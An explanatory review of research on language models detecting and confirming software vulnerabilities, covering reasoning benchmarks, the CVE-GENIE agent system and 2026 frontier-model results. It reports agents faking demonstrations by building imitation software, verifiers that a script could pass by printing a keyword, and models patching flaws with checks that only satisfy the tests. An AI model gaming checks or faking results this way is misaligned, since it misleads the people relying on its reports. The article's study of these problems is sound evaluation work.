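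The authors conclude that the models rely on pattern-matching instead of logic. The results fit that conclusion, but the authors capped each answer at 50 tokens (a few dozen words) and asked only for the chosen option. It is hard to follow a program through several conditions without writing anything down, so the test measures what these models could do without written reasoning. It doesn't show how misleading names affect the models, because the authors first replaced suggestive names such as "good" and "bad" with neutral words like "apple".

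Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Semantic Trap*, reused the seven trivial edits from the 2023 study. They further trained five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on real vulnerable and harmless functions. They trained one version of each model to give only a verdict and another to write out its reasoning first. After the edits, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points for the verdict-only versions, and mostly by 1.1 points or less for those that wrote out their reasoning.

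The models that wrote out their reasoning gave steadier verdicts but were not good detectors. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones, flagged 97% of vulnerable functions and 94% of their patched versions when it gave only a verdict. With written reasoning, it flagged 69% and 65%. It raised fewer false alarms but could still barely tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

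The drop in F1 should be read with the same caution. An earlier version of the paper breaks down the results for verdict-only models. On out-of-bounds writes, the edits reduced the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-Coder flagged from 92% to 70%, and the share of patched ones from 86% to 67%. The edits mainly made the model say "vulnerable" less often. Its accuracy only fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, since it had almost no ability to recognise the flaw even before the edits. Huang and colleagues find better evidence of pattern-matching by comparing test sets. The verdict-only Llama model was 81% accurate when the harmless functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, which suggests that it had learned what kind of code tends to be vulnerable but not what makes it vulnerable.

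Neither test includes a frontier model from 2026. The largest models in *SV-TrustEval-C* are GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3.1 405B. *SV-TrustEval-C* left out OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, because it was too slow and expensive. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran some of the 2023 programs on newer models, but they were comparing vulnerable code with its patched version. These results don't show whether today's best models would still clear a vulnerable function because of its name.

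## Confirming a reported flaw by running the code

A programmer who doubts a model's explanation can often run the program to see whether the reported flaw occurs. The model or a person builds an input that should trigger the flaw, then someone runs the program on it, using a tool to detect a crash or an action the program should never take. If a patched version exists, they run the same input on that as well. If the same thing happens, the input has triggered something other than the flaw the patch repairs.

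AddressSanitizer, a common tool for finding memory errors in C, adds checks that stop a program with an error report when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Given 31 ampersands, `encode_input` would stop at the first byte written past the end of its buffer. A repaired version would process the same text without an error.

A test can also count against an explanation if the input is chosen to check what the explanation predicts. According to codechat-bison's explanation, `encode_input` never checks the length of its input. If that were true, 500 ordinary letters would overflow the buffer, but the function would reject them. Someone who tried 31 ampersands instead would see an overflow and might well mistakenly conclude that the explanation was right.

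### Reproducing published vulnerabilities

Stringhini later worked on CVE-GENIE, a system that runs code in this way. It tries to reproduce flaws from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and is described in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025). Ullah, Pearce and Stringhini are the only authors on both this paper and the SecLLMHolmes study, and Stringhini is listed last on both.

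CVE-GENIE starts from a flaw that somebody has already reported, so it doesn't have to judge whether the code is vulnerable. It has to install the vulnerable version of the software, write a script that triggers the flaw, and write a verifier, a second script that runs the first and checks whether it worked.

The authors cite their earlier study as evidence that language models have trouble with long, complicated material and are limited in their reasoning. To make the material more manageable, they split the job among several agents (models that can use tools, such as a command line). One agent summarises the public information, another plans the installation, a third carries it out, and others write the two scripts. To compensate for the limited reasoning, they add critic agents, which read the logs of the other agents' work and report mistakes back to them.

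The critics matter because an agent can fake a demonstration. When an installation failed, some agents built a simplified imitation of the software instead. Verifiers can also be too easy to satisfy. One flaw in sqlparse, a Python library for reading database commands, causes a "RecursionError" on deeply nested input. The first verifier only checked for that word in the output of a failed run, so a script could have passed by printing the word and quitting. After a critic objected, the agent wrote a verifier that checks the library's version and that the error comes from the library's own code.

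The researchers tried CVE-GENIE on 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoff of its main models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In up to three attempts at each, it reproduced 428 (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. For 231 of the 428, the public report contained no demonstration to copy. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries but only 18% of those in desktop applications. It can't operate a graphical interface or follow a video demonstration. Exceeding the limits of $5 and 45 minutes caused 198 failures.

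In a smaller test, the researchers removed parts of the system and ran it on 15 vulnerabilities, chosen because the full system had reproduced them. It reproduced eight without critics, but had more false successes, and five without any feedback loops. A single o3 agent doing the whole job reproduced none. The full system's perfect score means little given how the vulnerabilities were chosen, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain why the single agent failed on all of them.

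CVE-GENIE therefore relies much less on a model's explanation than the 2023 tests did. It still relies on a model's judgement, because a critic model makes the final decision to accept a reproduction. In the researchers' tests, the critics were more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work.

### What frontier models found in 2026

By 2026, simpler set-ups were finding flaws that nobody had reported. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe tests of a model that Anthropic first released only to selected organisations. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and either demonstrated a flaw or reported that it had found none. Another copy of the model then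 judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines over a network. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had already tested heavily with automatically generated files. Memory errors like these can be confirmed almost automatically. Thanks to AddressSanitizer, Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in FFmpeg. All 112 bugs they reported to Firefox using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, were also real.

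A larger count comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme that gives companies access to Mythos Preview. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical in severity across more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of them by trying to reproduce each one and reassessing its severity. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

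These results supersede Ullah and colleagues' conclusion that models were not ready for this work. False alarms were a main reason for that conclusion, and here only about one in ten assessed findings was false. The false-alarm rate may have been much higher before filtering. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raised this objection to the April results, and the May figures don't fully resolve it, because the model had probably discarded many weak findings before anyone assessed the rest. Most findings also remain unchecked. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

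Few of the findings have led to repairs. VulnCheck, a security company, found that only 9.8% had reached the software's maintainers five months into the project. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher counted 217 repaired vulnerabilities after seven months. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, so the low count isn't evidence that the findings are false. Large companies with their own engineers have been faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. A ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished describes a Microsoft slide listing 90 critical and 141 important bugs that Mythos found in Microsoft's SharePoint collaboration software in April.

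Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how a later, unreleased model went further and produced five complete attacks on widely used software, including the Chrome and Safari browsers and the Linux operating system. A working attack is about the strongest confirmation that a vulnerability is real.

Logic bugs are harder to confirm because the program may never crash. It breaks a rule about what it is meant to do, for example by letting in a user who hasn't logged in. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a test on 21 known logic bugs. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers gave models the unpatched code and counted a bug as found if a model's input produced different results in the patched and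 unpatched versions. When an agent reviewed the source code with no hint about the broken rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The researchers assumed that a model that produced a successful input had reasoned correctly about the broken rule. A model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, so it might sometimes have succeeded without understanding the bug. That was probably rare, because a method that generates large numbers of test inputs found none of the 21 bugs under the same conditions.

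### An independent attempt

David and Gervais (2026) of University College London tested whether other models could find six flaws attributed to Mythos Preview. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, three models each made three attempts at each flaw. The researchers gave the models the right file but no description of the flaw, and marked the answers by hand. Only six of the 54 attempts succeeded: five by GPT-5.5, one by a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7, and none by Kimi K2. The Claude result is doubtful evidence about Opus 4.7, because the model's identifier is dated May 2025 and seems to belong to the older Claude Opus 4.

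The models usually chose another plausible flaw in the same file. They proposed 53 candidates, and a second round of model calls checked each one by reading the source. These checks sometimes approved a candidate that wasn't the flaw in question. It might still have been a real flaw, but the researchers didn't require a working demonstration, so the results don't show how many of the other candidates were real.

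This test did not repeat Anthropic's work, because it didn't use Mythos Preview and made far fewer attempts. Anthropic had run its set-up on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each independent run, it has a 3% chance of finding it in three runs and a better than 99.99% chance in a thousand. Every model failed to find the OpenBSD flaw in three attempts, but that doesn't rule out success in a large search. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence doesn't separate the model's ability from the effect of the search around it.

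*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested five other models on two of the same flaws. Given only the function with the OpenBSD flaw, DeepSeek R1 described the flaw correctly in one answer but concluded that the code was safe. Chat-bison had made the same kind of mistake in 2023. If DeepSeek had been able to build an input from its description and run the code on it, the crash would have shown that its verdict was wrong.

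### What a confirmed flaw leaves open

A crash confirms that the code has a flaw, but not that the model explained it correctly. GPT-4 correctly called `encode_input` vulnerable but blamed a harmless call to `strcat`. Running the function on 31 ampersands would have confirmed the verdict without correcting the explanation. Removing the `strcat` call and running the same input again would test the explanation better. The overflow would still happen, so `strcat` can't be its cause.

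People can also be surer that an attack works than of how it works. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking and writing up two attacks that Mythos Preview had built from known Linux flaws. Running the attacks gave full control of the machine, so they were very confident that the attacks worked, but "less so in our understanding of them".

Running the code also doesn't show whether an explanation matches how the model reached its verdict. An agent may test several suspected flaws before one test crashes the program, then write a neat explanation based on the error report.

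### Why a test without a crash doesn't show safety

Running the code can't confirm a "no flaw" verdict in the same way, because a test covers only the inputs tried. To overflow `encode_input`, at least 25 of the input's characters must be ampersands or angle brackets. Random text will almost never contain that many, so the function could pass a billion random tests and still be vulnerable. Testing every input is impossible, since there are more than 10⁷⁴ possible inputs of 31 bytes. But a short argument shows that a buffer of 156 bytes is large enough for all of them, because no character grows to more than five bytes.

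An agent's argument that code is secure has to be right. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes an agent that reads a function meant to reject mismatched colour formats and marks the code as secure. The agent misses that the function accepts one special format without making the comparison, and no crash alerts anyone to this kind of mistake.

Similarly, a repair that stops the original test input from working may block only that input. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two frontier models to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

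Formal verification offers stronger evidence of safety. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. This used to take experts years, but in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody has to trust the model's own account of why the code is safe, because a computer can check each step of the proof separately. People still have to decide which properties to prove, and a library can still have a flaw that those properties don't rule out.
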